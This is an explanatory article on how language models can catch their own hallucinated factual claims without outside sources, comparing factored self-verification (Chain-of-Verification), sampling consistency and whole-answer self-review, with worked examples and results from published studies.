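# Factored self-verification and sampling consistency for catching hallucinated claims

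## What a model can check without outside sources

A large language model writes text by predicting how a passage would continue. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and in the process it picks up many facts, such as dates, places and who wrote what. It also produces false statements that look like facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines these hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of the field, also includes fluent content that no external evidence supports, some of which may be true. The narrower definition is more useful for fact-checking. A claim is one statement that can be true or false by itself, and a hallucinated claim is a false one that the model states as fact.

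A system can't always look a claim up, because it may have no search tool and no database covers everything. The model can instead check its own first answer, the draft, for errors using only what it learned in training. Researchers call this way of working closed-book. The term goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which tested how well a model answers questions from its parameters alone (the numbers that training adjusts), with no documents supplied.

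### How a false claim gets into a draft

A model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The model's context is the text it can refer to at that step, including the user's prompt, any earlier conversation, and everything the model has written so far. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context to working memory and contrasts it with the training data.

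*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates how hallucinations can arise. After "Lionel Messi is a", the token "footballer" gets a high probability because the training data mention Messi so often. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread almost evenly over many tokens, but the model will still write a profession.

Suppose a model is writing a biography of an invented botanist, Elspeth Carnoy, and has reached "Elspeth Carnoy was born in Dundee in". It gives 1904 a probability of 0.40, 1907 0.35 and 1911 0.25. The year it writes depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so it writes 1904 every time. At temperature 1 it samples in proportion to the probabilities, so it writes 1904 in about two runs out of five. Either way, the reader sees a plain date, with no sign that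 the model gave most of the probability to other years.

Suppose the right answer is 1907. The same model may well get it right when asked directly when Carnoy was born, because the question is a different context and produces different probabilities. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models on the same factual questions, asked one at a time and bundled five to a prompt. All but the two smallest models got more of them right one at a time. In the bundled answers, accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact to 30% on the fifth. The paper calls it a retrieval failure when a model gets a fact right alone but wrong in the bundle, meaning that the model has the information but doesn't produce it in the longer task. A fact that is wrong both ways is a knowledge gap. In every model, knowledge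 gaps outnumbered facts that were right both ways. These were small open models, with at most 12 billion parameters, so we can infer little about today's leading systems from the percentages.

Errors also came in runs. After three wrong facts in a row, the chance that the next would be right dropped from 45% to 24%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as earlier errors causing later ones, which is plausible because the model's own mistakes stay in its context. But a model that gets three facts wrong about a topic probably learned little about it, which would produce runs even if no error influenced the next. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) attributes most of the decline in free-form writing to the model using up the facts it knows well and filling the remaining length with speculative detail. A direct question can repair a retrieval failure, but it is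 much less help with a detail the model made up because it had run out of facts.

Some gaps in a model's knowledge arise in pretraining, the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to decline to answer. Most benchmarks discourage this because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess always scores at least as well.

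### Two families of check

The simplest self-check is whole-answer review, in which the model reads its complete draft and looks for errors. The model may favor the draft simply because it is in the context, a bias called anchoring. Two methods keep the draft hidden while the model produces evidence to compare it with.

One way a model can check its own draft is to answer a separate question about each claim. Suppose the draft says, "Elspeth Carnoy was born in Dundee in 1904 and studied botany at Glasgow." The verification questions would be where she was born, in what year, and where she studied. In factored verification, the model answers each question in its own prompt, without seeing the draft. If it answers "1907" to the question about the year, the check flags the date because the answer contradicts the draft. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala,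 Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that works this way in its factored form. A looser version gives the model the whole draft in a new session, which removes the conversation that produced the draft but leaves the draft in view.

The other way is to draw repeated samples. The model answers the original prompt five more times at temperature 1, and each new biography is a resample. Sampling consistency is the degree to which the resamples agree with a claim. Suppose all five put Carnoy's birth in Dundee, four send her to Glasgow and one to Edinburgh, and they give the year as 1904, 1907, 1907, 1911 and 1904. Only two of the five support 1904, compared with five for Dundee and four for Glasgow, so the year is the claim to distrust. SelfCheckGPT scores the sentences of a draft similarly.

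Separate questions change the task from writing a biography to answering one short question, so they suit retrieval failures, where the model can give the right fact when asked directly but gets it wrong in a longer answer. Resampling repeats the same task and lets the answer vary by chance, so it suits catching guesses. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's own birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, and the disagreement alone would have been enough to reject any of them. Separate questions have the practical advantage of returning a candidate correction along with the flag.

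### Agreement as evidence of truth

Factored self-verification and sampling consistency both compare a model's answers with each other and treat agreement as evidence of truth. This works when wrong answers vary between samples. If a particular wrong date has a probability of 0.2 on each draw, the chance that five resamples all repeat it is about 3 in 10,000, so five matching answers are strong evidence against that kind of error. If the wrong date has a probability of 0.95, the chance is 77%, and the check will usually pass it. Neither method can distinguish a date the model repeats because it is right from one it repeats because the training data had it wrong.

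Resampling can miss errors that a model repeats consistently. Alansari and Luqman give the example of Thomas Edison as sole inventor of the light bulb, a simplification so common in print that a model is prone to reproduce it. Facts that have changed since training cause the same problem, because every resample gives the old answer. Resampling can also make true claims look doubtful. For example, a person can be both a lawyer and a politician, and if resamples alternate between the two, each claim will seem unreliable even though both are true.

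Kalai and colleagues prove that generating only valid statements is harder than classifying statements as valid or invalid, but their result does not show that a model can catch the errors in its own drafts. They turn a model into a classifier by accepting any statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. The model's rate of false output is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate, apart from some correction terms that are often small. That error rate is measured on a mix of half true statements and half errors picked uniformly at random. The errors in a draft are not a random sample, because the model found them probable enough to write, so they are also the errors the classifier is most likely to accept.

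Alansari and Luqman compare consistency checks with other ways of detecting hallucinations. Retrieval-based detection is the approach that brings in new evidence, because it compares the output with documents, but stale or irrelevant documents lead it to miss false claims or flag true ones. Other detectors read the model's internal states, often through a probe, a small classifier trained on the activity inside the network. They need access to the model's internals, and many also need labelled examples. Consistency checks need only the output text, so they also work on a commercial model behind an interface. Alansari and Luqman warn that uncertainty measures and consistency checks both struggle with confident errors, so combining them may add little. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that internal signals alone often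 miss falsehoods absorbed from the training data.

### Scoring a check

We can treat any check as a detector that flags claims as false. For example, a set of drafts might contain 100 claims, 20 of them false, and the detector might flag 25.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 false claims | 15 | 5 (false acceptances) |
| 80 true claims | 10 (false rejections) | 70 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags, 15 of 20, or 0.75. A false acceptance is a false claim that the detector doesn't flag, which happened here with 5 of the 20 false claims (25%). A false rejection is a true claim that the detector flags, which happened with 10 of the 80 true claims (12.5%).

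Precision depends heavily on the share of claims that are false. The same detector's precision rises from 0.60 to 0.94 when it is run on 100 claims of which 73 are false, even though its recall and rate of false rejection stay the same.

Most checks return a score and leave the user to choose the threshold above which to flag. Two summary measures cover all thresholds at once. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-rejection rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. As Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, explain, it is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1.0 for a perfect one, whatever the mix of claims. AUC-PR is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and its chance level moves with the mix. McDermott, Zhang and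 colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two in a form that makes the difference visible:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,[R(t)] \qquad \text{AUC-PR} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

Here π is the share of claims that are false, t is the score of a randomly chosen false claim, R(t) is the share of true claims that score above t, and F(t) is the share of all claims that score above t. If the scores are random, R(t) and F(t) are equal, so the fraction is 1 and AUC-PR is π.

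A detector's AUC-PR depends on the share of false sentences in the test set. For the best-known test set in the field, Manakul and colleagues had annotators mark 1,908 sentences that GPT-3 wrote in the style of Wikipedia articles, and 73% of them contained something false. A detector that assigns scores at random therefore gets an AUC-PR of 0.73 on that set. Suppose the share of true sentences a detector flags is always the cube of the share of false sentences it catches. When it catches half of the false sentences, it flags an eighth of the true ones. When it catches 90%, it flags 73% of the true ones, which makes it nearly useless as a filter. Its AUROC is 0.75. Its AUC-PR is 0.90 on a set with 73% false sentences and 0.42 on a set with 10%.

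Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend precision-recall curves for imbalanced data because precision directly shows users what share of the flags are correct. McDermott and colleagues dispute the general rule that grew out of this advice. In their analysis, AUROC gives equal weight to every neighbouring pair of claims that the detector ranks in the wrong order, while AUC-PR gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, so the choice should depend on the use. Mistakes near the top matter most to someone who has time to look up only the fifty most suspicious claims. If someone plans to publish whatever the detector passes, the main concern is false claims with low scores, and the false-acceptance rate at the chosen threshold is more informative than AUROC or AUC-PR.

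## Whole-answer self-review and the errors it makes

In whole-answer review, the model writes a draft, rereads all of it alongside the original question, and accepts or rejects it. An accepted draft becomes the final answer; otherwise, the model writes a critique and then revises the draft. For the biography of Elspeth Carnoy, the review prompt might be "Read this biography and report any factual errors." A good review would correct the year of birth from 1904 to 1907.

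The model can accept a wrong draft or reject a correct one. Even after correctly rejecting a draft, it can leave the text unchanged or replace one false date with another. Comparing accuracy before and after the review doesn't separate these errors, because repaired answers offset damaged ones.

### What happens after a rejection

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked the outcome of every rejection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. A reviewer saw each problem and draft, but not the correct answer, and either accepted the draft or rejected it with a written critique. After a rejection, Gemini received its draft and the critique and could revise once. Every correct answer was a plain number, so a program could grade the answers.

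The same 100 drafts went through four conditions: no review, review by Gemini itself, review by gpt-oss-20b (an open OpenAI model), and review by Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that could solve almost none of the problems. Llama rejected two drafts and changed no final answers, while the other two reviewers did much more.

| | Gemini reviews itself | gpt-oss-20b reviews Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 |
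| Correct drafts rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 |
| Wrong answer repaired | 9 | 12 |
| Wrong answer replaced by another wrong one | 23 | 12 |
| Wrong answer left unchanged | 9 | 3 |
| Correct answer made wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Correct answer left unchanged | 15 | 1 |
| Final accuracy (52% without review) | 58% | 64% |

Gemini's self-review caught more of the wrong drafts than the outside reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, but it also rejected 35% of the correct ones, compared with 2% for gpt-oss-20b. Only 15% of self-review's rejections led to a repair, compared with 43% of the outside reviewer's. In one problem about circles through sets of three points, the draft correctly answered 17. The self-review cited the nine-point circle, a real result in triangle geometry, as a reason the number must be smaller, and Gemini changed its answer to 7.

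Gemini's review rejected 18 of its own correct drafts. Gemini changed only three of them, and all three became wrong. In the other 15 cases it gave the same answer again despite the critique, which Tanveer calls revision inertia. The small number of damaged answers therefore makes self-review look safer than it is. If all 18 had become wrong, the final score would have been 43, well below the 52 that Gemini got without any review. A system that deleted every rejected answer would lose all 18 correct answers.

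Gemini was selective about which critiques it ignored, though. It changed 32 of the 41 wrong drafts that its review rejected, so the revision step worked as a second check, and a better one than the review. Of the drafts that the review rejected, 69% were wrong, compared with 91% of those that Gemini went on to change. But only 9 of the 35 new answers were right. If the same holds for factual claims, a change of answer is a good reason to flag a claim, but it does little to show that the replacement is right.

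The counts are small. The gap in false rejections, 18 against 1, is far too large to be chance, and the gap in repairs per rejection probably is too. But self-review's six-point gain over no review could easily be noise (p = 0.146), and so could its six-point deficit against the outside reviewer (p = 0.238). Sixteen of gpt-oss-20b's reviews hit a usage limit, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances. This could have lowered its false-rejection rate, but even if all 16 were reviews of correct drafts, it rejected only 1 of the remaining 36. Both reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each draft, so they may have judged steps to be missing that appeared earlier in the draft.

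### Self-review that accepts too much

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found errors in the other direction. They tested 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku to factual recall. Each model was prompted to act as a teacher evaluating a student's answer, and it reasoned about the solution before marking it "correct" or "incorrect". Each judged its own solutions, those of related models, and those of models from other families.

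They scored each pairing by verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the accuracy of all solutions. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the solutions the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. A system could come close to that gain by sampling new solutions until the verifier accepts one.

Gains were smallest when models judged their own work. Stronger solvers accepted more of their own wrong solutions but slightly fewer of those from other model families. Verifiers let through more wrong solutions when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Training for reasoning widened the gap, making Alibaba's Qwen models much better at solving problems but also more likely to accept their own mistakes.

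One reason may be that reasoning models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. If so, the errors left in a finished solution have already survived a check by the same model.

A phrase like "let me check" doesn't show that a model did any useful checking. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models did after reaching their first answer to a mathematics problem. Over 90% of the later reflections simply confirmed the existing answer, right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The reasoning after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

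### Why one study finds rejection and the other acceptance

Tanveer's self-reviewer leaned towards rejection, since it accepted only 7 of 48 wrong drafts. A poor reviewer without that lean could have had high rates of both false rejection and false acceptance.

The prompt probably explains part of this. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether correct and buggy versions of the same programs met a written description. With a plain yes-or-no question, OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in one benchmark. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, the model rejected 73.2%, and the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from four to zero.

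GPT-4o had to give its verdict before the explanation and the fix, so just asking for them shifted the verdict. Across all five models, almost half of the explanations for false rejections claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would expose it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. Unlike GPT-4o, one Mistral model rejected fewer correct programs in the same benchmark when it had to explain its verdict.

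Tanveer's reviewer had to write a critique for the next step to act on, which encourages fault-finding, whereas the teacher in Lu and colleagues' prompt only had to give a mark. This could plausibly explain the difference, but neither study varied the prompt, so the explanation is untested.

Models also respond differently to their own answers than to criticism. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. It then answered again, with its first choice either visible or hidden, sometimes alongside advice from a fictitious second model. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first choice was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. With its choice visible and no advice, it never changed its answer, a clear case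 of anchoring.

Yet when Gemma's first choice was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the advice's stated accuracy warranted. So a model tends to accept a draft shown without comment but move away from it when shown a critique. Gemma also kept its high-confidence answers in these runs, even against opposing advice. This may be why Gemini kept most of its correct drafts and gave up most of its wrong ones.

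The comparison also depends on the measure. Self-review comes out ahead on verifier gain, which can be calculated from Tanveer's counts. Gemini accepted 41 of its own drafts, of which 34 were correct (83%), for a gain of 31 points. The outside reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, accepted 72, of which 51 were correct (71%), for a gain of 19, although its 16 failed reviews count against it here. A false rejection only adds time when a system can draw another answer, but it can make the system lose a correct answer when it has to revise its existing draft.

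### Asking for a probability instead of a verdict

An accept-or-reject verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used a score called P(True) instead. The prompt gives the question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)". The user can trade false acceptances against false rejections by changing the minimum score for acceptance, without rewording the prompt.

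Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, code and other tasks. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and badly calibrated. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers that score 0.7 are right. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less for AUROC, so the scores became easier to interpret but not much better at ranking the answers.

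The models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between true and false, or that the model may just be overconfident about them. Showing a model five of its own samples before it judged one of them helped considerably with short answers but less with code and mathematics. P(True) still depends on the same learned facts as the draft, so it can be high for an error that the model repeats in every sample.

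A single score also works better for a one-line answer than for a biography. If a draft contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that the whole draft is true is only 36%. An accurate P(True) for the draft would therefore be low, even though 19 of the 20 claims are probably true, and it wouldn't show which one to distrust. The score also requires the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers don't always offer. Kumaran and colleagues couldn't get them for OpenAI's o1-preview.

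### Self-correction since 2023

Several early papers reported large gains from asking models to correct themselves. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of these gains depended on the answer key. The experimenters had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so the model never changed an answer that was already right. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without it, the score fell to 38.1% after one round of review, and GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds.

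Huang and colleagues argue that a well-prompted model's first answer is already close to the best it can do, and that asking it to find problems adds no information and may lead it to a worse answer. They also found that voting made better use of the extra computation. On the same mathematics problems, the majority answer from nine GPT-3.5 responses was right 88.2% of the time, against 83.0% for a debate between copies of the model that also used nine responses.

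*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* tested models that are now old, and later work has disputed parts of it. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that self-correction works if the temperature is zero and the prompt is unbiased. Huang and colleagues' earlier paper had already tried something close to this with GPT-4-Turbo, using a prompt that said its answer "could be either correct or incorrect". The model's mathematics score fell from 91.5% to 90.0% after two rounds. That is a difference of three questions out of 200, and the 2024 paper gives no error bars, so neither result settles much.

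Recent evidence suggests the task matters more than the settings. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite that Tanveer used. On logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, self-review raised Gemini's score from 61% to 83% and made almost no correct answers wrong. The model can check a solution to such a puzzle one condition at a time.

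On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, Gemini's score rose from 16.5% to 23.5% after self-review, even though the review turned more than half of its correct first answers into wrong ones. The score rose only because so many first answers were wrong. On a multiple-choice test with a baseline that low, even fairly careless changes can raise the score.

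When a model does change its answer, the new one is usually wrong. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) found that between 53% and 94% of changed answers were wrong, depending on the model and benchmark, across both self-review and debate. In Tanveer's self-review, the share was 74%. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) points to a problem at the earlier step of noticing the error. Models often failed to correct mistakes in their own output that they did correct when the same mistakes appeared as someone else's text. Reviewing the draft in a new session is one attempt to get around this.

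Factual claims are hard to check by whole-answer review. A model can check a solution to a logic puzzle by reading the puzzle, but to check that Carnoy was born in 1904, it has to recall when she was born, which is the same knowledge it needed to write the sentence. Lu and colleagues found smaller gains from verification on tasks of this kind than on mathematics and logic. Review did not help in Huang and colleagues' one closed-book factual test, where GPT-4 got 49 of 100 questions right before review, 49 after one round and 43 after two.

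## Answering check questions without seeing the draft (Chain-of-Verification)

Chain-of-Verification replaces a single review of the whole draft with short questions about the claims in it. Dhuliawala and colleagues used the same language model for every step and gave it no search tool. The model therefore relies only on its own knowledge, as in whole-answer review, but it recalls each fact in a different context.

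### From draft to corrected answer

In the main Chain-of-Verification example, a user asks for politicians born in New York. The model's draft answer names Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others. The model then receives the request and the draft and writes verification questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" It answers that Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens (part of New York City) and Bloomberg in Boston. Finally, it receives the draft with the questions and answers and writes a new list, which keeps Trump and leaves out the other two.

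ChatGPT actually made the mistakes in the example, in 2023. It listed Clinton and Bloomberg as born in New York but gave the right birthplaces when asked about each person, so the errors came from retrieval rather than missing knowledge. Listing the politicians born in a city is probably harder for a model than giving one politician's birthplace, since most writing about a politician is organised around the person.

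For biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues split the draft into short passages and had the model write a question for each fact in them. The final prompt gives the model the original passage, then the questions and answers under the words "From another source", although they came from the model itself, and asks for a passage consistent with both. The label may help, given the *Self-Correction Bench* result on mistakes presented as someone else's, but Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't test a version without it.

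Chain-of-Verification hides the draft only while the model answers the check questions. The model needs the draft to write those questions and chooses which claims to check, so a false claim that gets no question goes unchecked. The model also needs the draft to write the final answer, and the draft's claims could bias it again at that step.

### What each version puts in the prompt

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested four versions, which differ in how far they separate the answers from the draft.

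| Version | Prompt that answers the questions | How the model compares answers with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The request, the draft, and the questions and answers written so far | While rewriting |
| Two-step | All the questions, without the draft | While rewriting |
| Factored | One question, without the draft or the other questions | While rewriting |
| Factor+revise | One question, without the draft or the other questions | In a separate prompt for each question, before rewriting |

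All the prompts contain a few worked examples. In the joint version, the model can copy a false date from the draft into its answer and so miss the error. The two-step version prevents this, but the model still sees its earlier answers. If it has just answered that Elspeth Carnoy studied in Edinburgh, it may be more likely to give her an Edinburgh employer in the next answer. The factored version removes this influence.

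In factor+revise, the strongest version, the model also gets a cross-check prompt containing one fact from the draft, one question and its answer. It labels the fact consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent, and writes out the consistent part. If the draft says "Carnoy was born in Dundee in 1904" and the answer is 1907, the model should keep Dundee and drop the year. The rewriting step then builds on the consistent facts, so this version is designed more to remove doubtful claims than to correct them, even when the answer contains a possible correction.

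Separate prompts take more computation. With one question per fact, a draft with 17 facts needs 17 prompts for the answers and, in factor+revise, another 17 for the cross-checks. They can run in parallel, so waiting time increases less than computation does.

The word "factored" comes from work on question decomposition. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) had a model break a question into subquestions, answer each in its own context, and combine the answers, so that its stated reasoning would better reflect how it reached its answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues adopted the name because their method also answers each question separately, although its questions come from an existing draft.

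### Results on lists and short questions

The experiments used Llama 65B, an open 2023 Meta model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The first test had 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", with varying professions and cities. The correct names came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Precision (the share of listed names that were correct) was 0.17 for the drafts, 0.29 for the joint version, 0.36 for two-step and 0.32 for factored.

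These gains came from shortening the lists. Drafts averaged 0.59 right names and 2.95 wrong ones. Factored verification cut these to 0.38 and 0.79, removing 36% of the right names and 73% of the wrong ones. The joint version removed 31% and 67%, so hiding the draft caught somewhat more errors but also lost somewhat more correct names.

Across all 56 lists, two-step and factored verification each kept about 21 right names, but two-step kept about 38 wrong names and factored kept about 44. That difference is too small to show that answering the questions together, as two-step does, is better.

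Hiding the draft mattered more on a harder set of 55 questions from Wikipedia categories, such as endemic orchids of Vietnam. Precision was 0.12 for the drafts, 0.15 for joint, 0.21 for two-step and 0.22 for factored, so most of the gain came from removing the draft from the prompt. The published counts of right and wrong names don't match these precisions for two-step and factored (0.50 right and 0.52 wrong would give 0.49 for two-step, not 0.21), so it's unclear how many right names were lost on this test.

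A third test gives the best evidence that the method can correct errors as well as delete them. It used 418 closed-book questions with several short answers each, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. Factored verification raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall, the share of the correct answers that the model gave, from 0.38 to 0.46. Deleting answers alone could not have raised recall. The joint version reached the same precision but a recall of only 0.42, so hiding the draft helped the model find more correct answers but not remove more wrong ones.

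### Biographies and the FactScore

For longer text, Dhuliawala and colleagues asked for biographies and measured them with FactScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in *FActScore* (2023). A language model splits each biography into atomic facts, meaning statements that each contain one piece of information. An automatic checker then looks for support for each fact in Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts with support:

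$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

T is the number of facts in the biography, and S is the number the evidence supports. "Elspeth Carnoy was born in Dundee in 1904 and studied botany at Glasgow" contains three facts. If Wikipedia supports Dundee and Glasgow but not 1904, the score S/T is 67%. Deleting the year would raise it to 100%, and so would deleting everything except her birthplace.

FactScore doesn't penalise omissions, so we need the number of facts as well as the score. The last two columns below give approximate counts, calculated by multiplying the average number of facts by the average score.

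| | FactScore | Facts per biography | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor+revise halved the number of wrong facts and removed about half a correct fact per biography. This is a much better tradeoff than on the Wikidata lists, where the check removed a third of the correct names.

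Of the total gain of 15.5 points, 4.9 came from asking verification questions with the draft still in view, 2.9 from hiding the draft and separating the questions, and 7.7 from the explicit cross-check. About half of the gain therefore came from the cross-check, which doesn't hide anything new from the model as it answers.

The joint version had 31% fewer wrong facts than the draft and 16% fewer right ones. The factored version had 42% fewer wrong facts and 20% fewer right ones. With the cross-check added, the factored version had 52% fewer wrong facts than the draft and only 5% fewer right ones. Without the cross-check, the model had the same kind of answers, but it had to compare them with the passage and rewrite the passage in one step, and it seems to have dropped many correct facts in the process. The cross-check gives it the easier task of comparing one fact with one answer. Dhuliawala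 and colleagues tried the cross-check only on biographies and only with the draft hidden, so we don't know how much it would have helped the joint version.

With factor+revise, Llama 65B scored higher overall than ChatGPT (58.7) and PerplexityAI (61.6), which searches the web before answering. However, ChatGPT's biographies were almost three times as long and contained about 20 correct facts, compared with Llama's 8.8. PerplexityAI was better on very rare facts, where Llama probably had knowledge gaps that check questions could not fill.

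Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that FactScore and its successors give credit for any supported claim, even one that has nothing to do with the question. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method they tested that wrote long answers. They studied training methods, not Chain-of-Verification, but they found that changing the evidence source or the judging model changed scores more than any of the methods did. A three-point gain on one automatic metric is therefore weak evidence, while the 7.7 points from the cross-check are more convincing.

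### Why open questions work better than yes/no questions

Hiding the draft does little good if the question repeats the draft's claim. ChatGPT correctly answered 29 July 1957 when asked for the birth date of Fumio Kishida, a former prime minister of Japan, but it said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then said in the same reply that he was born at a hospital in Washington, D.C.

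Dhuliawala and colleagues compared question types on the Wikipedia-category lists. In the factored version, precision was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. In the joint version, it was 0.15 with either type. This pattern fits anchoring, because a yes/no question repeats the draft's claim, which exposes the model to that claim even when the draft is hidden but adds no new exposure when the draft is already in the prompt. The three-point gap comes from only 55 lists, though, so its size is less persuasive than the overall pattern.

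The model wrote the yes/no questions in that comparison itself. A fixed template that asked whether each name answered the original question did worse, with a precision of 0.16 in the factored version. The template makes the model judge every condition at once, whereas a question the model writes can require it to recall only one fact.

An open question can also leak part of the draft through what it assumes. "Who taught Elspeth Carnoy at Glasgow?" implies that she studied there. If she studied in Edinburgh, the model may invent a Glasgow teacher, and comparing its answer with the draft won't expose the wrong university. "Where did Elspeth Carnoy study?" avoids this because it doesn't name a university. The same problem can arise in any method that generates questions from claims.

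### What 17% and 70% measure

Dhuliawala and colleagues support the method with a comparison from the Wikidata test. Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, yet the model answered about 70% of the verification questions about them correctly. The two figures measure different tasks, so they don't show a fourfold gain in accuracy from asking directly.

The 17% is the share of names the model came up with that fit the request, while the 70% is the share of correct answers to questions about names already given. To clean up a list, a check only has to decide whether each name belongs on it. On these lists, a rule that rejected every name would be right 83% of the time, so the 70% doesn't by itself show that the check is good.

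A wrong name survives the check only if the model's answer about that person's birthplace happens to be the city in the request. Suppose a draft has 100 names, 17 right and 83 wrong, and the model answers 70% of the questions correctly in both groups. It would confirm about 12 of the right names and reject the other five. It would correctly reject about 58 of the wrong names and give a false birthplace for the remaining 25 or so. If those false answers were spread over many cities, few would match the request, and the check would reject nearly all of the wrong names.

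The factored version kept 64% of the right names and 27% of the wrong ones, or about 11 of the 17 and 22 of the 83. The loss of right names is close to what the 70% predicts. But the number of wrong names kept is close to the maximum, as if nearly every false answer had repeated the city in the request. The model may sometimes have given the same wrong birthplace with or without the draft in view. The rewriting step may also have kept names that the answers contradicted, which would fit the large gain from the cross-check on biographies. These figures aren't enough to tell how much each contributed. Some names may also have been wrong because of the profession, not the city, and the 70% may differ between right and wrong names.

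Obaid ul Islam and colleagues asked a model the same questions singly and in bundles, which is a fairer way to measure the benefit of asking separately. They also found a benefit, but a much smaller one than the difference between 17% and 70% suggests.

### Checking claims against a text

A model can also check each claim separately against a source text instead of relying on its memory. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) does this for summaries of research papers. It splits a summary into claims and gives a model each claim along with the source text. The model estimates the probability that the source supports the claim, and the method multiplies these probabilities to score the whole summary.

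George and Stuhlmüller describe Chain-of-Verification as effectively the same method as theirs, but the two leave different things out of the prompt. In Chain-of-Verification, the model answers a question from memory without seeing the claim. In George and Stuhlmüller's method, the model has to see the claim to compare it with the source, so the prompt leaves out only the other claims. Unlike Chain-of-Verification, their method also counts a true claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't support it.

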